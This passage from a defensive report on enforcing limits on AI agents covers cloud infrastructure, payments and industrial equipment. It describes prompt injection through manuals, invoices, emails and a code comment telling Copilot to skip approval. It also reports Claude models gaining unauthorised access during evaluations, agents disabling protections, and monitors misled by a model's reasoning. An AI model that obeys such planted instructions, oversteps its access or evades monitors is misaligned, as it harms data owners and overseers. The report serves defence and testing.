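| Rename with a `moved` entry | One changed word and a few lines linking the two names | Record the new name; delete nothing |

A search of the files for "delete" or "destroy" finds nothing in either case. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting, which is meant to protect an object, doesn't help here because it is part of the database's description. After the rename, it protects `orders_db` and leaves `orders` unprotected.

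A rule on the plan catches the problem:

deny if some object r in the plan has "delete" among its actions and type(r) is not on the list of disposable types

The list of what the agent may delete might contain web servers and temporary caches. The rule blocks the deletion of anything else, so it protects a new kind of storage from its first day. It also covers replacements, in which Terraform deletes an object and creates it again because the provider can't change some property in place. When the boundary blocks a rename, the agent can add a `moved` entry and submit a new plan, which passes.

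The check needs some care to be reliable:

- The boundary has to apply the exact plan it checked. Terraform can save a plan to a file, and it refuses to apply a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since.
- The boundary should compute the plan itself, in an isolated environment with read-only credentials. Some configurations make Terraform run an outside program while planning, so even planning can have effects.
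- A plan can include scripts that run when Terraform creates an object, and it doesn't show what those scripts will do. The simplest rule is to refuse such plans.
- A plan doesn't list what the provider will do in response, such as deleting backups along with a volume, as Railway did.

Smith also describes a product from Encore, a Stockholm company, that avoids the situation. Developers declare in their application code that a service needs a database, and Encore's platform creates one. If they remove the declaration, Encore asks a person to confirm before it deletes the unused storage. The founders say agents don't need access to the cloud account. The design is sound if it works as described, but the description comes from an interview with the founders, who are selling the product. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover every AWS resource, and customers can still manage the rest with Terraform.

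### Limits in the cloud account

Someone can misconfigure a plan check, or an agent can bypass it with another tool, so the cloud account should also block the most damaging requests.

On AWS, a company can put its accounts in an organisation and set a ceiling on what anyone in an account may do. Like the data owner's ceiling in OBPE, it can only narrow other permissions:

effective permissions = granted permissions ∩ ceiling

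If a colleague gives the operations agent full administrator rights during an outage, the permission ceiling still prevents the agent from deleting a protected database. Administrators set the ceiling from a separate management account, and the agent must have no way to obtain that account's credentials.

Permission ceilings are coarse, so a permission to delete storage volumes normally covers those in use as well as the unused ones the operations agent deletes as part of its job. The company could make an exception based on tags, but it would then have to stop the agent from editing them. Keeping production data in one account and disposable resources in another is easier to verify. The ceiling on the production account can prohibit all deletion, while the agent remains free to clean up in the other account.

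Many cloud databases also have deletion protection, a switch that makes the provider refuse a deletion until somebody turns it off. In the rename example, this would save the `orders` database even without a plan check. But the refusal would come only while Terraform was applying the plan, possibly after it had made other changes. An agent that tends to work around obstacles could also turn the switch off and try again, so the ceiling should prohibit turning it off. If the provider's permissions don't separate the switch from ordinary edits to the database, the plan check has to refuse any plan that turns it off.

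#### Backups under separate authority

Backups are the last protection, and they work only if whatever destroyed the original couldn't destroy them too. Let P be the set of credentials that can delete the production data, and B the set that can delete its backups. The company needs:

P ∩ B = ∅

Both sets include credentials that can be used to obtain others, such as an administrator account that can reset any password. The PocketOS token belonged to both sets.

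It is practical to keep the backups in a separate account with different administrators. The production account can add copies but not change or delete them, and a retention lock prevents even the backup administrators from deleting a copy before its retention period ends.

If the company backs up its data every six hours, it can lose up to six hours of orders to a deletion. It also needs to keep backups for longer than damage is likely to go unnoticed. If a faulty script corrupts addresses for a month before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for two weeks, every remaining backup contains corrupted data. The company should periodically restore a backup into an empty account, since a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

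### Testing a decision against the machine's history

False sensor readings can defeat a correct rule, as they did on the spacecraft that crashed. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that plan maintenance. Such an agent receives a prediction of how long a machine will last, looks up the procedure in a manual and issues a work order. An attacker who plants instructions in the manual or slightly alters the sensor readings could take a healthy machine out of service or keep a failing one running.

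ConfGuard's first check relies on the physical fact that a machine's remaining life can't rise without a repair and falls by at most one cycle with each cycle of use. The monitor takes the earlier predictions it accepted for the same machine, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each, and uses the median as its reference.

Suppose the last three predictions were 82, 80 and 81 cycles, made three, two and one cycles ago. Carried forward, they become 79, 78 and 80, and the median is 79. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, the monitor accepts a new prediction of 77. It sends a prediction of 30 to a person because the machine can't have aged that fast, and it does the same with 120 because machines don't get younger. (The real monitor makes an exception for new machines, whose predicted life stays at a fixed maximum for a while.)

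The tolerance comes from the histories of healthy, unattacked machines. The operator chooses ρ, the average share of ordinary readings that may go to a person unnecessarily. This limit is guaranteed only if there are at least 1/ρ − 1 complete histories (19 for a rate of 5%, 99 for 1%) and the new machines resemble those in the histories.

The second check compares the agent's decision with a fixed policy. ConfGuard puts a margin of 27.9 cycles on each side of the prediction. The policy calls for immediate maintenance if the upper end of this range is below 25 cycles, no action if the lower end is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. With a prediction of 70 cycles, the range is 42.1 to 97.9, so the right decision is an inspection.

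Suppose a planted bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate replacement, but the agent still truthfully reports 70 cycles. A check on the reported number would pass the order because 70 is within the range. ConfGuard rejects the order because it compares decisions instead.

Under these thresholds, an engine predicted to have two cycles left gets an inspection, not an order for immediate maintenance, because the upper end of the range is below 25 only if the prediction itself is below −2.9 cycles. A plant that copied the design would need a more accurate predictor or different thresholds.

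#### Results on simulated engines

Arunkumar and colleagues tested the first check on 10,196 stretches of data from 100 simulated aircraft engines. They assumed an attacker who knows the tolerance and stays just inside it. With a fixed range of plausible values as the defense, the attacker could trigger a false alarm in 52.9% of cases where the engine was healthy and hide 15.1% of cases where it was close to failure. With ConfGuard's check, these figures were 4.6% and zero, but 2.7% of ordinary readings were sent to a person unnecessarily. A statistical outlier detector stopped a standard attack completely, but an attacker who adapted to it succeeded in 50.4% of cases.

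They then added a language model as the agent. The table shows how often each type of attack succeeded.

| Protection | Planted text | Altered readings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule in the prompt | 29% | 54% |
| History check only | 26% | 8% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 88% |
| Both checks | 0% | 12% |

Used alone, the decision check made altered readings more dangerous. Without it, the agent sometimes responded to a suspicious prediction by ordering an inspection, which was harmless. The check counted the inspection as an error and made the agent order the maintenance that the false prediction called for. Enforcing a correct rule on bad data can therefore produce worse results than letting the agent decide.

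Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the zeros follow from the definition of success. An attack counts only if it changes the urgency of the work order, and the check rejects every such change. Planted text still corrupted other fields, such as a part number, 16% of the time. Adding a check on where each field came from reduced that rate to zero.

A patient attacker does much better, because each accepted prediction becomes part of the reference for the next one and the attacker can move the reference a little at a time. An idealised version of this attack caused a false alarm in 63.8% of healthy cases. To prevent this, the monitor needs a reference that the attacker can't influence, such as a technician's periodic measurement with a separate instrument.

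A similar test could work for the cloud operations agent. If a dashboard shows traffic falling from 3,200 requests a second to 50 within a minute, a measurement failure is more likely than a real loss of customers. The boundary should hold any proposal to shut down servers until a second source confirms the drop.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in power stations and waterworks. The most detailed official advice on using AI in these systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands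 and New Zealand.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They still see uses for AI, and describe predictive models working close to the equipment, for instance to spot a failing part. Language models typically stay in the business network, where they may work on exported data.

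CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. Under such a design, a maintenance agent would receive copies of the readings and return a recommendation, but could not log in to a pump's controller. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want plants to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation.

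Plants may not be able to run manually for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports an industry coalition's warning based on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. CISA and its partners add that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed for manual operation. Most plants should therefore fall back on conventional automation that engineers maintain and test, and use manual operation only to cover a short gap.

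Later guidance covers agents in general. In May, ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, and international partners advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the guidance as recommending that organisations put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would rule out much of what the operations agent does, unless deletion protection and separate backups make its mistakes reversible.

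In October, US agencies followed with ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Evidence that the risk to equipment is practical emerged the same month. In an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI agents found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Plant operators can't assume that their control software is too obscure for an agent to misuse.

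### Hardwired interlocks

An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous combination, such as a pump running while its tank is full. If an agent sets the pump's speed, a gateway can limit the speeds it may request, and the pump's controller can stop the pump when a level sensor reports a full tank. The interlock is a float switch below both of these controls, wired into the motor's power circuit. When the water lifts the float, the switch opens and cuts power to the motor, whatever the agent, gateway or controller has requested.

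The switch also works without an operator. If the water rises 4 centimetres a minute and the switch is 20 centimetres below the rim, the tank would overflow five minutes after the water reached the switch if nothing stopped the flow. An operator who took ten minutes to notice an alarm and respond would be too late.

A float switch meets Anderson's three requirements about as well as anything can. The motor's current always flows through it, nobody can reprogram it over a network, and a technician can test it by lifting the float. It also responds directly to the water, so the kind of false readings ConfGuard looks for don't affect it. Large plants need more complicated protection and often use programmable safety instrumented systems. These should have their own sensors and no connection through which the agent could change their settings.

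These advantages disappear if the agent can adjust the interlock, even if the company allows it for a practical reason, such as avoiding unnecessary stops when conditions change. The interlock is there for cases in which the agent, its data or the boundary's software is wrong, and in those cases the agent's adjustment would probably be wrong too.

Interlocks can enforce only simple, fixed limits. A float switch can't detect whether the agent is pumping the right liquid. Stopping a cooling pump is dangerous, so the hardware has to guarantee a minimum flow instead. An agent might also come to rely on a float switch to stop a pump in normal operation, which would wear out the switch and hide the fault in the agent's control. After the switch trips, the pump should therefore stay off until a person has inspected and reset it on site.

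People can still disable an interlock, as technicians sometimes do by bridging one during repairs. A maintenance agent that can't reach the float switch may be able to write a work order telling a technician to disconnect it. The boundary should treat any work order that mentions safety equipment as a request to change the protection, and hold the order until a safety engineer approves it.

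## Testing the boundary and accepting it for use

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the evaluations, and the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released products have. Trying to open an outside web page before each run would have exposed the error.

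Anthropic wrote in its August 31 account that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It should also have had a procedure for confirming that a sealed environment was sealed, explicit limits in the prompt, and monitoring that could stop a run. For most evaluations, it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The models were also at fault. Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

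Anthropic's first search for cases covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage of that scan, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do the following:

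- Verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and without internet access, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other ways when it doesn't.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment.
- Monitor every run and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

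Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. But another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A test connection avoids this weakness because its result doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

### Six tests before release

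The retailer should test the complete boundary, starting each test with a real tool call and using a test account at the payment processor. It should judge the result by the payment the processor receives, because the boundary's own log may be wrong.

| Test | Failure it reveals | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of each limit | A rule with the wrong number, unit or comparison | Any decision that differs from the written rule |
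| Generated cases for the adapter | A translation that changes the amount, currency or order | Any payment that differs from what the engine checked |
| Loss of the engine or a data store | A check that fails open, or loses earlier refunds when it recovers | A payment without a decision, or a stored total below the amount paid |
| Delayed and duplicated requests | Double payments and race conditions | Two payments for one refund, or more than $2,000 in 24 hours |
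| Stale data | Decisions based on facts that have changed | A payment based on data older than the permitted age |
| Adaptive attack by a separate team | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Any payment that breaks a rule, however small |

Limit tests come in pairs, such as $500 and $500.01 for a single refund, or $50 and $50.01 on an $80 order with $30 already refunded. The tester should also test the rules together, because an engine can apply each one correctly and still combine them wrongly. A request can meet or break each of the retailer's four rules, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The boundary should allow the request that meets all four, hold the one that lacks only an approval, and deny the other 14. A wrong refusal should block release too, because it means the engine isn't applying the rule the retailer agreed to.

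To test the adapter, a program generates thousands of tool calls along with the correct translation of each, much as Tether's developers did for flows of data. The calls should vary in currency, rounding, and missing or unexpected fields. For example, many payment processors take amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 8,000 means $80 in dollars but ¥8,000 in yen, which has no cents. If the adapter always divided by 100, the policy engine would check a refund of ¥80 while the processor paid ¥8,000. Comparing the policy engine with a reference model wouldn't catch this, because both would receive the wrong amount.

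To simulate lost services, the tester stops the engine, the orders database and the store of running totals one at a time, both before a request and halfway through it. Slow replies need a separate test because a timeout often runs different code from a crash. Recovery also needs a test, though it is easy to forget. If the store fails when the day's total is $1,900 and an engineer restores a backup from noon, when the total was $1,200, the boundary will allow another $800 and the retailer will have paid $2,700 that day. The boundary should therefore rebuild the total from the processor's list of payments before it allows any more refunds.

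The tester checks for problems with delays and duplicates by sending requests twice, dropping the processor's replies and submitting many refunds at once. If 50 requests for $100 arrive together and the total is zero, exactly 20 should succeed. Race conditions may appear only occasionally. If one appears in 1 of 1,000 runs, the chance of not seeing it is 74% in 300 runs and 5% in 3,000. The tester can make the race far more likely by inserting a pause between reading the total and updating it.

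In the stale-data tests, the tester changes a fact just before the payment. For example, an employee might refund an order through the processor's website while the boundary is still reading a copy of the orders database that is 30 seconds old. The policy can also be out of date. If the retailer lowers the cap from $500 to $300, the tester should measure how long each gateway keeps allowing $400.

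For the last test, the retailer should give a separate team the code, the policy and full control of what the agent proposes. Because the team doesn't need to trick the model, it can replace the model with its own program and adapt its attacks after every refusal. A second exercise with the real model can measure how often the agent proposes actions the boundary has to stop. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends using both people and AI systems as attackers, but using AI systems only where actions outside the agreed scope can't harm critical systems.

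When a test fails, the developers should fix the fault, keep the test permanently and rerun the whole test programme, because a fix for double payments, for example, can easily break recovery after a crash.

### What a benchmark score supports

A security benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks against an agent and measures how many succeed and how much ordinary work the agent still completes. The results are useful for comparing two defences on the same attacks, or for noticing that an update has made a defence worse.

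Even if every attack in a benchmark fails, other attacks may still work. If 600 attacks all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the success rate of similar attacks, but an attacker will look for a different kind. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. If a retailer gives its agent a tool that isn't in the benchmark, the score doesn't cover that tool.

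### Proving or refuting a defence

Dongol instead defines security precisely enough for a proof checker to verify that a defence provides it. The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Requiring that outsiders never learn private data would be too strict, because a useful agent reveals some of it on purpose, such as the user's free times when it answers a meeting request.

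The definition considers pairs of runs. Two runs leak the secrets s₁ and s₂ if the attacker sends the same text in both but observes different behaviour. An agent is relatively secure if:

every pair (s₁, s₂) that the real agent leaks is also a pair that the reference agent can leak

In one of Dongol's examples, an agent with a tool for fetching web pages looks up a private account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. Suppose the email causes the model to send the number out in a web request. If the number is 1111 in one run and 2222 in another, the attacker sees the difference. The reference agent never fetches a page for this task, so it can't reveal that difference. The first agent is therefore insecure, and anyone can repeat the test with the same email and two numbers.

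One possible repair is a fence, which withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The monitor then denies the request in both runs, so the attacker can't tell them apart. Dongol proves that a fence works for every plan and every untrusted text if it withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call and nothing later restores them. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets. It doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from timing.

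Dongol proved or refuted the security of 25 small agents, using about 31,600 lines in the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. Some results apply directly to boundary design. Restrictions that start after the agent first reads untrusted data leave a gap. If a user approves only the next use of the email tool, an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send a different email. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can measure reply times may still learn something.

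For payments, a companion paper on unwanted actions, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), is more relevant. It requires that the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs, could also produce any sequence of effects that an attacker can cause. In its example, a user tells an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent obeys an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment to Mallory, it fails, because the reference agent never pays twice. If it obeys an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, it passes, because an ordinary invoice naming Mallory would have had the same effect.

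Even if that verdict looks wrong, it shows that the weakness is in the plan, which relies on the invoice to identify the payee. The retailer can avoid the same weakness by taking the card from the order record. The reference agent could then never pay another card, so a real agent that did would not meet the definition.

The companion paper also describes a support desk where a model checks customers' credentials. If an injected instruction makes the model accept anybody, the desk still passes the separate tests for leaks and for unwanted actions, but it fails a combined test that requires the same reference runs to reproduce both. The desk passes the combined test exactly when it never accepts the same input for two different valid credentials. Ordinary software that compares a login token with one customer's record should meet this condition easily.

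Neither definition applies to the current refund agent. Both require a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text, but the refund agent's model chooses each call as it goes. The retailer could rebuild the agent around a fixed sequence: read the message, extract the order number, look up the order, check the refund, pay the original card and reply. The rebuilt agent would be less flexible with unusual complaints. The retailer would also have to show that the real system meets the proof's assumptions, including complete mediation and correct execution of the plan.

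As with David and colleagues' theorem, a monitor that refuses everything satisfies both definitions, so the retailer still needs a benchmark or a trial to find out whether the agent can do its job.

### Keeping the boundary working

A check that seldom has to act can break without anybody noticing. Suppose the check on deleting production storage breaks λ times a year on average, and a test every T years finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. For small λT, the check is broken for this share of the time:

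average share of time broken ≈ λT ÷ 2

The company in the earlier example could accept the check failing on 0.002 of deletion attempts. If it estimates that the check breaks once in five years, λ is 0.2 per year and T can be at most 0.02 years, or about seven days. With a yearly test, the check would be broken nearly 10% of the time. The formula assumes that faults occur at random, but configuration changes also cause them, so the company should also run the test after every configuration change.

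The weekly test must use the live boundary because a copy may have different settings. For the operations agent, the company can list an empty volume as production storage and try to delete it from the agent's position. The retailer can request a $501 refund to a card it owns. Each test passes only if the boundary blocks the request, logs it and alerts the right person. If a test fails, the company should stop the agent and review everything it has done since the last successful test.

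The company also has to control who can change the policy. Dongol recounts a case, CVE-2025-53773, in which a source code comment contained instructions for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to stop asking the user for approval and then execute a command. The policy should be stored where none of the agent's credentials allow changes, either directly or through the build system. The author of a change shouldn't be able to approve it. Each logged decision should include the policy version, and emergency exceptions should expire automatically. For example, if a manager raises the daily cap to $5,000 during a product recall, it should return to $2,000 on a set date.

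Companies should monitor denials and overrides by rule, tool and model version. A sudden rise in denials could mean an attack, a change in the model's behavior or a mistake in a rule, while a fall to zero could mean that the check has stopped working. A second person should review a random sample of overrides, because the first reviewer may be wrong. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use too long. NIST (2026) describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment as still nascent, so companies will have to work out many of the details themselves.

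Changes to the system require different amounts of retesting:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Trials of how often it makes bad proposals and how it responds to refusals; harmful actions within the limits |
| New tool | Hazard analysis, list of credentials, and all six tests for that tool |
| New policy version | Comparison with the old version, limit tests and the live test |
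| New gateway, database or operating system | Attempts to go around the boundary, loss of services, duplicates and stale data |

A new model doesn't affect the proof that the engine applies the rules, unless a model is part of the boundary. If the retailer uses a second model as a guard, updating the guard means measuring again how many of the agent's errors it misses.

### Five hundred false alarms for each real one

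A detector can catch every harmful action and still be impractical if harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a guard catches all of those but also blocks 5% of legitimate actions. Out of a million actions:

- harmful actions blocked: 100
- legitimate actions blocked: 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

The guard blocks about 500 legitimate actions for each harmful one, so only 0.2% of its alarms are correct. Of the retailer's 40,000 refunds a year, it would block four harmful ones and about 2,000 legitimate ones. If each blocked refund takes three minutes to review, staff would spend about 100 hours a year on reviews.

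Their judgement may also get worse. In the permission experiment described earlier, people approved at least 40% of the overreaching actions they were shown. If the retailer's reviewers did the same, they would approve one or two of the four harmful refunds even if all four were detected.

The guard's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% to produce only one false alarm for each real one. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 legitimate actions with no wrong blocks. The retailer can collect these actions before release by having the guard log its verdicts while staff still issue the refunds.

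A guard is easier to use if it checks only the actions that could do the most harm. Suppose 5% of refunds are above $200, and three of the four harmful refunds are among them. If the guard checks only those 2,000 refunds, it will wrongly block about 100 a year, or 33 for each harmful one. It will miss the fourth harmful refund, but that refund can't cost more than $200.

### Records that an outsider can check

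After a disputed refund, an auditor or a customer's bank may want to know who authorised it, under which rule, and what happened. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes one record for each action, called an action certificate, with the same structure whichever software runs the agent. The "proof" consists of evidence that somebody can check later, not a mathematical proof. For a $300 refund, the software would fill in the certificate at five points:

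1. Before the action, it checks the policy and finds that the refund needs approval.
2. It opens the certificate with the requester, the order, the amount and the destination.
3. It records what the decision relied on, such as the order's balance and the day's total.
4. It waits for the manager's decision and stores the manager's identity and the time.
5. It adds the outcome, including the processor's payment number.

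The certificate also records whether the approval could have stopped the action. An ordinary log might show a refund as "approved" whether the software paused it for approval before payment or imported the approval afterwards. Refused and abandoned actions get certificates too, so an auditor can tell a refusal from a missing record.

To check a certificate, Wang's software recalculates the decision from the stored evidence and looks for missing data, altered contents, a changed policy or a different risk result. It also calculates receipt completeness, the share of expected stage records that arrived:

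completeness = expected records received ÷ records expected

If the software expects four records (before the input, before the tool call, after the tool call and before the output) but receives only two, completeness is 0.5. In Wang's test, completeness was 0.516 because the test deliberately included agent systems that report only after the fact. An auditor should ask for this number before relying on the certificates.

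Wang tested the design on 96 cases, running 24 scenarios on each of four kinds of agent system. The software chose the expected treatment (allow, simulate first, require approval or block) in every case, but Wang hasn't published the scenarios or the exact thresholds, so others can't repeat the test. A comparison with parts of the system removed is more informative, because it shows that correct decisions alone don't prove the records are trustworthy. Without the part that protects the records from change, the software made the same decisions, but none of its records had a stable fingerprint.

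Any later change to a record changes its fingerprint, or digest. If the retailer keeps both the records and the digests, it can rewrite both, so it should send each day's digests to the auditor. An unaltered record can still be false, for example if the adapter recorded the wrong amount, so the auditor should compare a sample of certificates with statements obtained directly from the payment processor.

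### An assurance case for the refund agent

An assurance case connects all this evidence to a specific claim, so that a reader can look for the weakest step in the argument. The retailer's main claim might be: "The refund agent cannot make us send a refund that breaks our four rules, whatever its model proposes." This claim does not cover whether each refund is deserved.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
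|---|---|---|---|
| The rules limit the losses we care about | Hazard analysis, reviewed by finance | We have listed all the serious losses | An unacceptable loss with every rule satisfied |
| Every refund passes through the boundary | List of keys; failed attempts from the agent's server | No other key can send refunds | A payment at the processor with no log entry |
| The engine checks what the processor pays | Generated cases for the adapter | The processor's format hasn't changed | An amount that differs between the log and the processor |
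| The engine applies the rules correctly | Cedar's proofs and comparison tests; analysis of our policy | The solver and the compiled program are correct | A decision that differs from the written rules |
| The daily cap holds during faults | Tests of crashes, recovery and simultaneous requests | The clock and the database's locking work | More than $2,000 paid in any 24 hours |
| The boundary still works | Weekly live tests; change records | The boundary treats test refunds like real ones | A forbidden test refund that goes through |

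The last column matters most after release. Each observation needs someone to look for it and a response agreed in advance. For instance, if the daily comparison with the processor finds a payment without a log entry, the retailer should suspend the agent's key immediately and investigate afterwards, because even a $5 payment of this kind shows that not every refund passes through the boundary.

Someone who didn't build the boundary should assess the case and have the authority to block its release. For a small retailer with a $2,000 daily cap, a qualified colleague from another team may be enough. A company whose operations agent could destroy customers' data should use a separate organisation. The person whose budget would bear the loss should then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

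An outside assessor also needs enough access. For its investigation of the incidents described above, the evaluation group METR has an agreement with Anthropic that initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. A vendor that gives its assessor only a demonstration and a policy document can't expect the same confidence in the result.

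### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

As of December 5, 2026, the agent guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, isn't binding on retailers. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking companies how they identify agents and control their access. In an August post, NIST drew on the replies to describe identity and authorisation practices that put agents at risk. Booth (2026) continued the series on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

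The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary too. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Several of the practices suit both example agents, including running drills, using independent auditors and verifying containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker instructed, so it wouldn't cover a customer tricking the refund agent with hidden text. The retailer should still investigate that as thoroughly as a control incident.

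Article 14 of the EU AI Act will be binding, but only for high-risk AI systems. The version adopted in 2024, quoted in *Article 14*, expects the people overseeing a system to be able to do the following:

- notice their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that human oversight is for risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and cybersecurity. A stop button therefore doesn't replace the enforcement boundary.

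Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the change entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on October 21, 2026. The briefing adds that only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

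An ordinary shop's refund agent probably won't count as high-risk, though payment and consumer law still apply to it, and financial supervisors have their own expectations of banks. The operations agent is harder to classify if it runs critical infrastructure, where the Act covers safety components. The European Union has narrowed "safety components" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those meant only for automation or efficiency. An agent that only adds and removes servers would normally be excluded, but an AI guard that exists to prevent dangerous commands might count as a safety component.
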